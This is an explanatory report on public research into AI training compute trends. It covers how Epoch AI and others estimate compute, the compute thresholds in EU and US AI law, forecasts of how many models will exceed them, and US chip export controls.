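# Public research on AI compute trends: its value to regulators and its spillover to investors

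## What compute trend research is, and the argument for publishing it

Compute trend research uses public evidence to estimate how much computing power ("compute") goes into AI models, what it costs, which hardware supplies it, and how fast all of these grow. The best-known producer of such estimates is Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Defenders of publication say governments need the estimates to write rules and make plans. Critics reply that the same estimates attract money to AI development and let rival companies and states see how far behind they are. The dispute depends partly on how good the estimates are, which depends on researchers' methods.

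### Training compute as a guide to capability

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. During training, a model processes a large body of data and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Its training compute is the total FLOP this takes. (FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed.) Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the training compute of frontier (leading-edge) language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

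Researchers track this total because it predicts performance. When a developer trains language models of similar design on more and more compute and data, their error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve, regular enough to extrapolate. These curves are called scaling laws, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites two papers on them, Kaplan et al. (2020) and Hoffmann et al. (2022), as the reason for estimating compute. Scores on coding and reasoning tests also rise with compute. The relation is tight within one family of models but looser across families, because developers differ in their data and methods.

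Compute is also a practical measure for regulators. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's in-house science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, that outsiders can check the figure, and that it tracks cost and so identifies the richest developers. They consider it the best available proxy for capability before a model's release, but describe how it is weakening. Better algorithms get the same performance from less compute. Some recent models improve by reasoning longer when they answer a question, which adds nothing to the training total. Further training after the main run, known as post-training, can improve a model with very little compute. In one openly documented case, a post-training step on Tülu 405B took roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the original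 training, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

OpenAI's releases also show that more training compute does not always mean a more capable model. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. A ranking by compute alone would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but still uses it as the most appropriate approach for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

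### How an outsider estimates it

Developers rarely publish a model's total training compute, so outsiders estimate it using one of two standard methods. Both multiply inputs that are hard to find.

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch assumed a utilisation of 0.3:

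2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

That 0.3 is a guess from comparable models. At 0.5, the top of the range Epoch considers typical for large runs, the estimate would be two-thirds higher; Erben and colleagues give a wider range, 20% to 60%. Chips also run about twice as fast each time the number of digits per value is halved, so a wrong guess about the number format doubles or halves the estimate. Reported chip-hours can also cover more than one model. Meta reported 3.3 million hours for its Llama 2 family, of which the largest model accounted for 1.72 million, so attributing the total to that model would nearly double its estimated compute.

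The parameter-based method ignores the machines and counts the arithmetic that the model requires:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. To process a token, a model of the usual design performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of six. Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI also applied the hardware formula to this model, using the 1.72 million chip-hours and a utilisation of 0.4, and got 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 9%.

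The parameter formula gives too high an estimate if an outsider counts all the parameters of a "mixture-of-experts" model, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The formula also leaves out operations added by very long texts, but Erben and colleagues find that this effect is small in practice. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

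Erben and colleagues applied both methods to 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is close agreement for this kind of work, but it comes from the best-documented models, and the models that matter most to a regulator often have the least documentation.

Neither formula specifies which compute to include in the total. Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned experimental runs and the compute used to generate reusable artificial training data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly everything a developer spends on a project, because a narrow definition encourages developers to move work outside it. They cite DeepSeek-V3, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a direct cost under $6 million. They note that this figure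 excluded the cost of a stronger model from which DeepSeek-V3 had learned. Careful researchers with the same evidence could therefore publish different totals.

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch fits curves that relate test scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses them to estimate how much compute would explain the undisclosed model's scores. Because these estimates derive compute from capability, they cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts capability, and Epoch warns users to drop them from any such analysis.

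Epoch gives each record one of three labels for its 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within about 31. GPT-4's estimate is Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. A Speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an interval of about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, so it cannot establish whether the model exceeds a legal threshold of 10^25. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 10 equals nearly a year and a half of growth. Trends fitted to many models are more reliable than single estimates because individual errors partly cancel, unless most of them are in the same direction.

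### Epoch AI and its database

According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine-learning models, and became an organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute. Its database covers models from 1950 onwards and held 3,731 of them by late November 2026. It records each model's developer, date, parameters, data, hardware and cost where Epoch could find or estimate them. Training compute is available for 1,429 models (38%) and training cost for 6%. Measured utilisation is available for only 63 models, so the hardware method often relies on an assumed value.

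Staff and an automated weekly search add new models, and Epoch AI's *AI Models* sets a target of adding major releases within two weeks. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* describes coverage as best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010. The documentation counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute at release, but the database's front page uses the top ten, so anyone who uses the label in a rule needs to know which definition applies.

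The institute has since expanded beyond models to publish data on chip sales, chip ownership and large data centres. In September 2026 it added estimates of the computing capacity that leading developers use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Anyone may download and reuse the data for free if they credit Epoch. The institute also takes on commissioned work and lists the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among its partners.

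### The argument for publishing, in four steps

Defenders of compute trend research rarely set out their case in full. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Governments need these numbers, for compute thresholds (levels of training compute above which a law applies to a model), for export controls on chips, and for planning.
2. Governments cannot get the numbers as well in any other way.
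3. The extra AI investment that the published numbers cause is small.
4. Therefore the gain from publishing outweighs the harm.

The gain in this argument is the research's governance value, the improvement in public rules and planning that would not have happened without the published trend data. The harm in premise 3 is the investor spillover, the AI investment that would not have been made without that data.

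Premise 1 draws on a wider case for regulating AI through its hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute suits this purpose because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can deny chips to a buyer, compute is measurable, and a handful of firms control key steps of chip production. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and share. Among other uses, Sastry and colleagues propose that governments estimate the present and future AI capabilities of companies and states from public information about compute. Regulators can also use this information for planning. A regulator that must supervise every model above some compute level wants to know how many there will be. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to project the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their projections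 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A range that wide can justify asking for flexible staffing, but it gives little help in deciding how many people to hire.

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because the same paper by Sastry and colleagues proposes that governments require AI developers and cloud companies to report training compute, and that states keep an international register of AI chips. A government with those powers would have better figures than any outsider on companies within its reach. But it would still lack them for companies abroad, and it would have no figures from before reporting became mandatory.

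Premise 3 is a causal claim, so the evidence for it has to come from what investors did. Even if it is true, a small spillover alone is not enough to support the conclusion. The governance value must also be larger than the harm, so it must be more than a possibility.

The racing objection is that published trend data mainly helps rival companies and states judge who is ahead and what catching up would cost, a harm that premise 3 leaves out. The newer datasets give this objection some support. A rival can now look up Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

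The objection does not affect premise 1, since governments may need the numbers however useful rivals find them. It casts some doubt on premise 2, because a confidential briefing could give officials the same figures without giving them to competitors. It mainly challenges the inference from the premises to the conclusion. A race can get worse without new investment, for instance if a laboratory learns that it is behind and shortens its safety testing without changing its budget. All three premises could then be true and the conclusion false. However, a rival gains only what it did not already know, and a figure that may be wrong by a factor of ten is a poor basis for deciding that one has fallen behind.

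### Four grades of reliance

Whether governments "use" compute trend research depends on what counts as use. Four grades, from weakest to strongest, keep the claims apart:

1. Cited: an official text refers to the data.
2. Commissioned: a public body asked for the research or paid for it.
3. Used in the analysis: the data fed the calculations or comparisons behind a decision.
4. Decisive: the decision would have been different without the data.

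Evidence for one grade does not establish the next, because a commissioned report can go unread and an official can base an analysis on a free report that nobody commissioned.

The study by Erben and colleagues shows how far the evidence usually reaches. It is commissioned work, one of its four authors is Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, and its charts draw on Epoch's data. The group of experts to which it belongs also gave input on the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models that the European Commission (2025) issued that summer. The annex to the guidelines sets out a hardware-based and an architecture-based method of estimating training compute, the second of which is the parameter-based method under another name. That makes a reasonable case for the third grade but falls short of the fourth. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both estimates and regulators to take the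 geometric mean, whereas the guidelines let providers choose either method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission could also have drawn on guidance on measuring training compute that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published in 2024.

The decisive grade, where the data changed a decision, is the hardest to show because it requires knowing what officials would have done without the data, and governments seldom publish the options they dropped or why. Governance value, by definition, requires this grade. Citations and contracts make it more likely that the data changed a decision, and the case for publishing has to rest on how much more likely. The same test applies to investor spillover. A fund manager who shows clients a chart of training compute has cited the data, but may well have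 bought the shares without it.

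## Compute thresholds in law and the data they depend on

A law with a compute threshold works only if somebody knows roughly how much compute AI models use. Thresholds are therefore the natural first test of premise 1, that governments need trend data. The European Union (EU), California and New York have all written thresholds into law, and the US federal government applied one for just under fifteen months.

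### What a threshold does

A compute threshold is a first filter for models big enough to deserve a closer look. Once a model's training compute passes the threshold set in law, its developer takes on duties such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety plan. Passing the threshold does not show that the model is dangerous.

The filter can come early because developers plan large training runs well in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a provider can usually be sure that a model will exceed it one to three weeks before the main run begins, when there is no model to test yet.

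A compute threshold can include models it should leave out and miss models it should include, and the AI Act lets the European Commission correct both errors. According to the Commission's guidance, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

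To set a compute threshold, officials need trend data showing how much compute today's leading models took. They also need the data to forecast how many models will cross the threshold, so that they can hire enough people to examine them. Because models and methods keep changing, they also need the data to tell when the threshold no longer picks out the models they meant to cover.

### The figures in law

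One of the AI Act's two compute figures is 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 51*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official online text, a general-purpose model trained with more than this amount is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its provider must assess and reduce "systemic risks" (the Act's term for large-scale harms), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

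The second figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission introduced it in its July 2025 guidelines as an indicative criterion for models that generate text, speech, images or video, though a model above it may not qualify and one below it may. The Commission says it corresponds to the compute that developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The one-billion figure comes from a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act. By the parameter formula, 10^23 FLOP would train such a model on roughly 17 trillion tokens (10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9)), close to the 16 trillion that the same formula implies for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so the figure describes a small model trained on about as much text as a very large one.

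Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company needs the original figure to apply this test, but developers seldom publish it. Outside estimates may therefore help companies comply with the Act as well as help officials enforce it.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both figures were interim, and the Commerce Department could replace them. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that, for American companies selling in Europe, the reporting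 duties overlapped with the EU's rules for its most capable tier of models. In January 2025 the Biden administration reused the 10^26 figure in an export rule that covered model weights. A few days later, on 20 January, President Trump revoked the executive order.

States then adopted the same threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26 operations and, after amendments in early 2026, a similar revenue test.

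### How lawmakers arrived at 10^25 and 10^26

The public record on why the EU AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 is thin. After negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, Commission officials suggested at a press conference that the figure was meant to capture the frontier models of the day. They added that legislators had not discussed whether it would cover particular models such as GPT-4 or Gemini, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reported from the same event that developers would have to work out for themselves whether the rules applied to them. Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission in 2025, said only that the figure was "likely" meant to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting.

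If that was the aim, someone must have had an idea of how much compute the frontier models used. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, and the public estimates, including Epoch's, relied on second-hand reports. Compute trend research could therefore have informed the choice, but no public document shows that it did, and officials could have heard a figure from the companies. The choice also needed very little precision, since any estimate for GPT-4 between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have led to the same power of ten.

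Even less is known about the choice of 10^26. The executive order gives no reason for the figure, and no account of how the White House chose it has come to light. The largest 2023 model in Epoch's data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the drafters set the threshold above every model then known, presumably to cover the next generation. California and New York kept the number, and the simplest explanation is that they copied it, which would require no trend data.

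The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers for the public, contains its clearest reference to Epoch's work. It puts the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros and links to Epoch's 2024 cost study. A citation is the weakest form of reliance. The 10^25 threshold was already law when the page appeared, so the cost estimate cannot explain why legislators chose it. The citation does show that the Commission considered Epoch's estimate good enough to repeat under its own name.

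### How many models will cross the line

Trend data is more clearly useful for the second need, forecasting the number of models. The fullest attempt, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), estimated how many models would exceed the legal thresholds each year up to 2028. Kumar did the work as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

Kumar and Manning's evidence on past models comes from Epoch's list of "notable" models. A model qualifies if it has over 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train, has more than a million monthly users, set a performance record or has undisputed historical importance. About 450 entries had a compute estimate. Kumar and Manning fitted their model to the 296 from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because Epoch adds models some months after their release.

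They began with the total compute that the industry will use for AI. Epoch's data showed the training compute of all listed models growing 6.3-fold a year. A separate forecast put the growth of AI computing at 3.4-fold: about 2.25-fold from more and better chips, times 1.5 for the rising share of those chips that leading developers put to work. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, so the growth rate they used was

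(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

They describe the weighting as subjective. They assume that 40% of this compute would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. Published estimates of the share vary widely, and one of Epoch's own models estimates it at 90% in 2024 and 70% in 2028.

The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In Epoch's data, a group of models ten times bigger than another group received roughly ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of the year's training compute, and those in the next tenfold band down used 8.6%. Kumar and Manning assumed this pattern would hold and that the largest run would use between 5% and 50% of each year's total. They ran their model 1,000 times and got the following results.

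| Median forecast (90% interval) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, total by year end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP, total by year end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows describe absolute thresholds, which stay fixed until somebody changes them. The last row describes a frontier-relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run to date. The counts for absolute thresholds climb faster each year, while the frontier-relative count stays at 14 to 16 new models a year.

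The reason lies in the pattern of sizes. If a group of models ten times bigger gets ten times as much compute, and each model in it needs ten times as much, then every tenfold band contains about the same number of models. In a simplified version of the forecast, the number of new models above a line in a given year is

new models ≈ (1 ÷ s) × ln(largest run ÷ line)

where s is the largest run's share of the year's training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. For a frontier-relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest run, the ratio is always 10, and ln 10 is about 2.3. With s at 0.16, the middle of the assumed range, that gives about 15 models every year. For an absolute threshold the largest run keeps moving away from the line. If it grows 4.1-fold a year, the logarithm increases by about 1.4 a year, so each year brings roughly nine more new models than the year before. The medians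 in the table fit this well: they imply 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48.

The forecast depends much less on growth, which enters only through a logarithm, than on the largest run's share of compute. Changing growth from 4.1 to 3.4 or 6.3 changes the extra nine models a year to about eight or twelve. A share of 5% would put about 46 models a year over the frontier-relative threshold, and a share of 50% about five. The forecast of a steady 14 to 16 models a year holds only if a few very large runs account for about as much of the industry's compute as before. Epoch's past data vary more than the forecast, with 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

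Kumar and Manning tested the method by running it for 2020 to 2023 and found every actual count inside the 90% interval. This is weaker evidence that the forecasts will hold than they believe, because they drew the method's inputs from the same years. Later counts give a slightly better check. The median forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch had found 24. By mid-April 2025 Epoch counted 30, six of them released in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the median forecast of 45 but inside the interval.

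The EU's rules do not cover all of these models. Some Chinese models never reach the European market, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies that heavily modify existing models, however, add to the total. The notability test adds a bias that will grow with time. A 10^25 FLOP model was near the frontier in 2023 and almost certain to make Epoch's list, but by 2028 it may be a minor release that nobody records.

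These problems matter less for planning than they seem to. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. That is about one person for every two models at the 2026 median of 77, and even the bottom of the interval, 51, exceeds the number of staff. An official could therefore learn from Epoch's data, without knowing the exact count, that the unit cannot examine every model above the threshold in depth. The interval in the study by Erben and colleagues, which reached 2,007 models, also came from Epoch's data, so the difference in width comes from the modelling.

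### When to move the line

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not reopen the Act itself. Deciding when an amendment is necessary requires evidence about the state of the art. The obligation also reveals a mismatch in the law, which targets the most advanced models at any given time but identifies them by a fixed number.

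Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argued that 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also proposed reviews twice a year, covering how many models the threshold catches, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. Because training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for compute to double. The regulator could publish its expected range for future thresholds so that developers are not surprised in the middle of a training run.

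On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would offset only about two years of growth in the number of covered models. The higher threshold would cover 24 models by the end of 2026, about as many as the 10^25 threshold covered two years earlier, and 47 by the end of 2027.

A frontier-relative threshold would avoid these repeated revisions, and Erben and colleagues consider one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would now put the threshold at 5 × 10^25, between the EU and US figures. But a legal duty would then depend on the compute of a single model, often one whose developer has disclosed little. If the estimate were off by a factor of three, the threshold would be too. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading laboratories could time or shape their disclosures to move the threshold,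 and that a changing threshold may make it harder for developers to plan. They lean towards a permanent expert body that reviews the number continuously. A frontier-relative rule would rely on trend data more heavily than any existing law does, unless developers had to report their compute.

The EU has so far been slow to act on the evidence. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary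 legislation* (2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act, still has 10^25, and the Commission's website still displayed it in late November.

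On the grades of reliance, this case reaches only "commissioned". The Commission paid for the study by Erben and colleagues, which Epoch's director co-wrote, but more than a year later it had not adopted the study's main recommendation on the threshold. The Commission may have weighed the data and decided to keep 10^25, for example because efficient smaller models now deserve attention too, but it has not published any such reasoning. The French and German position also suggests that, if the threshold does rise, industrial policy may have contributed more than data on training compute.

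California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department will therefore need trend data regularly, and its recommendations should show whether it uses Epoch's estimates.

### Whether compute still works as a filter

Compute thresholds work only if training compute identifies the models that need regulating. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that the thresholds governments have written are short-sighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older large ones, developers add a good deal of ability after the main training run, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which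 scale. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

Reasoning models have strengthened Hooker's case, because the extra time they spend on a question adds nothing to the training compute total. OpenAI released one such model, o1, about two months after her essay. Two companies that give the same model different amounts of time could get quite different abilities from it. *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by early 2025 EU officials were looking for other criteria, because reinforcement learning and more efficient training were undermining the compute test before the rules had taken effect.

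Erben and colleagues recommend keeping compute thresholds, but they find that compute only weakly predicts a model's average score over many tasks and does not reliably predict its score on any one task. This is awkward for regulators because the harms that worry legislators come from particular abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.

The thresholds also depend on which compute is counted. DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after the main run, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. California's law counts that later training, which closes part of the gap, but no threshold counts the compute used to answer questions. The study would also leave out the compute spent on generating reusable synthetic training data, whereas a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.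 A model close to 10^25 FLOP could be above or below the threshold depending on which view the Commission follows.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to the general objection in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that regulators should not choose safety measures based on compute alone. They argue that compute should be used to trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should determine what happens next. They consider compute better suited to this than the alternatives because a capability test needs a finished model and the number of users is known only after release. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, so that study's support for thresholds is not a fully independent second opinion.

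A compute threshold works well as a filter when it catches a harmless model, because the provider loses some time and can contest the classification. It works less well when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, because nothing then triggers the test. The Commission can designate such a model, but somebody has to notice it first. The EU AI Act also relies on developers to declare their own figures. In November 2026, an open letter from several civil society groups, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those on compute.

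The risk from models below a compute threshold depends on where new abilities first appear. Erben and colleagues note that developers have so far mostly put efficiency gains into bigger training runs instead of spending less. If that continues, dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the largest models, which a threshold near the frontier will cover. But GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests the pattern may not always hold. Once an ability exists, others can usually reproduce it with less compute, and a threshold that keeps rising with the frontier will miss these later models.

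Regulators therefore have to decide which models they want the threshold to catch. If they want to catch the first model with a new ability, they should raise the threshold as training runs grow, and they can use Epoch's data on the largest runs to estimate roughly how fast. Catching every model with a given ability would instead require lowering it as algorithms improve, which means knowing how much compute the same performance takes each year. The evidence for frontier models is poor because the experiments are too expensive for outside researchers. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators might have to fund those experiments themselves.

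## Export controls and estimates of national computing power

Officials who write an export control on chips must judge how much computing power a whole country has, how much it can produce itself, and how much a given shipment would add, whereas a compute threshold concerns only one model. Premise 1 of the case for publishing also covers these judgments. Two rules written by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, provide tests of that premise: the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 and a January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

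### What an export control has to measure

Chip performance is the easy part of estimating a country's computing power, because officials can take the figures from the maker's data sheet. US rules measure it by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Multiplying by the bits stops a chip from looking better merely because it works with shorter numbers. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

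US export controls use total processing performance (TPP) to sort chips into categories. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that pack that performance into a small enough area. Without the second test, a buyer could get around the limit with many small, dense chips. TPP doesn't measure memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, so the rule for Nvidia's H200 also limits memory speed.

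Officials need to know how many chips a country has to judge the effect of a shipment, but that number is hard to measure. A shipment of 100,000 chips would triple the capacity of a country that has 50,000 but add only 2% to that of a country that has five million. Estimates of what a sale adds also depend on the baseline, which can be everything the country owns or only what it would otherwise acquire that year.

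### How analysts estimate a national stock

No government publishes a count of the AI chips on its territory, so outsiders build one from parts:

national stock = imported chips + domestic production + smuggled chips − retired chips

To estimate a country's chip imports, analysts start with worldwide sales and estimate the share that went to that country. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes both numbers from Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200, by the end of 2025. Its survey of AI supercomputers placed 74.4% of the world's AI compute in the United States in early 2025 and 11.5% in other countries outside China, which leaves about 14% for China. Analysts can survey only the clusters they can find, and owners of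 restricted chips in China have good reason not to disclose them.

To estimate domestic production, CNAS used two forecasts of how many chips Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, because China would run short of the fast memory they need. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer chip, the 910D. CNAS converted both forecasts into H200-equivalents (the number of H200s with the same total TPP), averaged them and got 390,000.

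CNAS's figure of 390,000 is the average of two widely different forecasts. CNAS assumed that a 910D matches an H100, which has the same TPP as an H200. The average works out only if a 910C counts as about three-quarters of an H200. On that basis, SemiAnalysis's forecast comes to about 227,000 H200-equivalents and Bloomberg's to about 553,000, or 2.4 times as many. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, gives a separate range of 227,400 to 606,400 a year. CNAS warns that output could be much higher if China solves its memory shortage.

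Smuggling and front companies can make such estimates badly wrong. According to CNAS, researchers found in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips for its 910B processor from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. That is more than either forecast of Huawei's 2026 output, even after adjusting for the 910B being a weaker chip. An estimate made a few months earlier from Chinese factory capacity would have missed all of these chips.

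Even a perfect count of chips would not show who uses them, since a Chinese company can rent computing power in another country and a foreign customer can rent it in China. National estimates can therefore show that the United States has several times China's computing power, but they are much less reliable for judging whether a particular sale would increase China's supply by half or double it.

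### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration issued the framework a week before it left office. Its two main parts were a control on the weights of the most powerful models and limits on chip exports to most of the world.

Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who steals them has the model. The framework required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published them) trained on more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally refuse a licence unless the recipient was based in the United States or a close ally. President Biden's earlier executive order had used the same figure without giving a reason. The bureau argued that a lower limit would achieve nothing, because developers had already stored smaller models around the world and foreign suppliers offered comparable ones. It also said that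 government experts expected models above the limit to make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security.

The control's compute limit could move, much like a frontier-relative threshold. Open models were exempt, and so was any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. The limit would therefore rise to the amount of compute needed to match the best open model. Officials at the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to work out that amount from benchmark scores, but for leading models they would have had little public evidence.

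The chip limits sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in 18 allied places, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten of the EU's 27 members, could generally buy advanced chips after certifying that they would meet certain conditions. For China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, the framework kept the existing restrictions. Every other country, including India and Poland, could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Its government could double the allowance by giving Washington security assurances.

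A data-centre company that passed a security review got a separate and larger allowance in each country where it was approved. Every figure in the schedule of allowances equals a round number of chips with a TPP of 15,825, so the drafters evidently counted in H100s. The allowance began at 40,000 of these chips in the first quarter of 2025 and rose to 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

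The company allowances are the clearest sign in either rule that officials needed trend data. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had studied how large a cluster developers need to train the biggest models and how fast those clusters would probably grow over three years. It then set the allowances about 12 months behind the frontier, which required a forecast of the kind that Epoch publishes.

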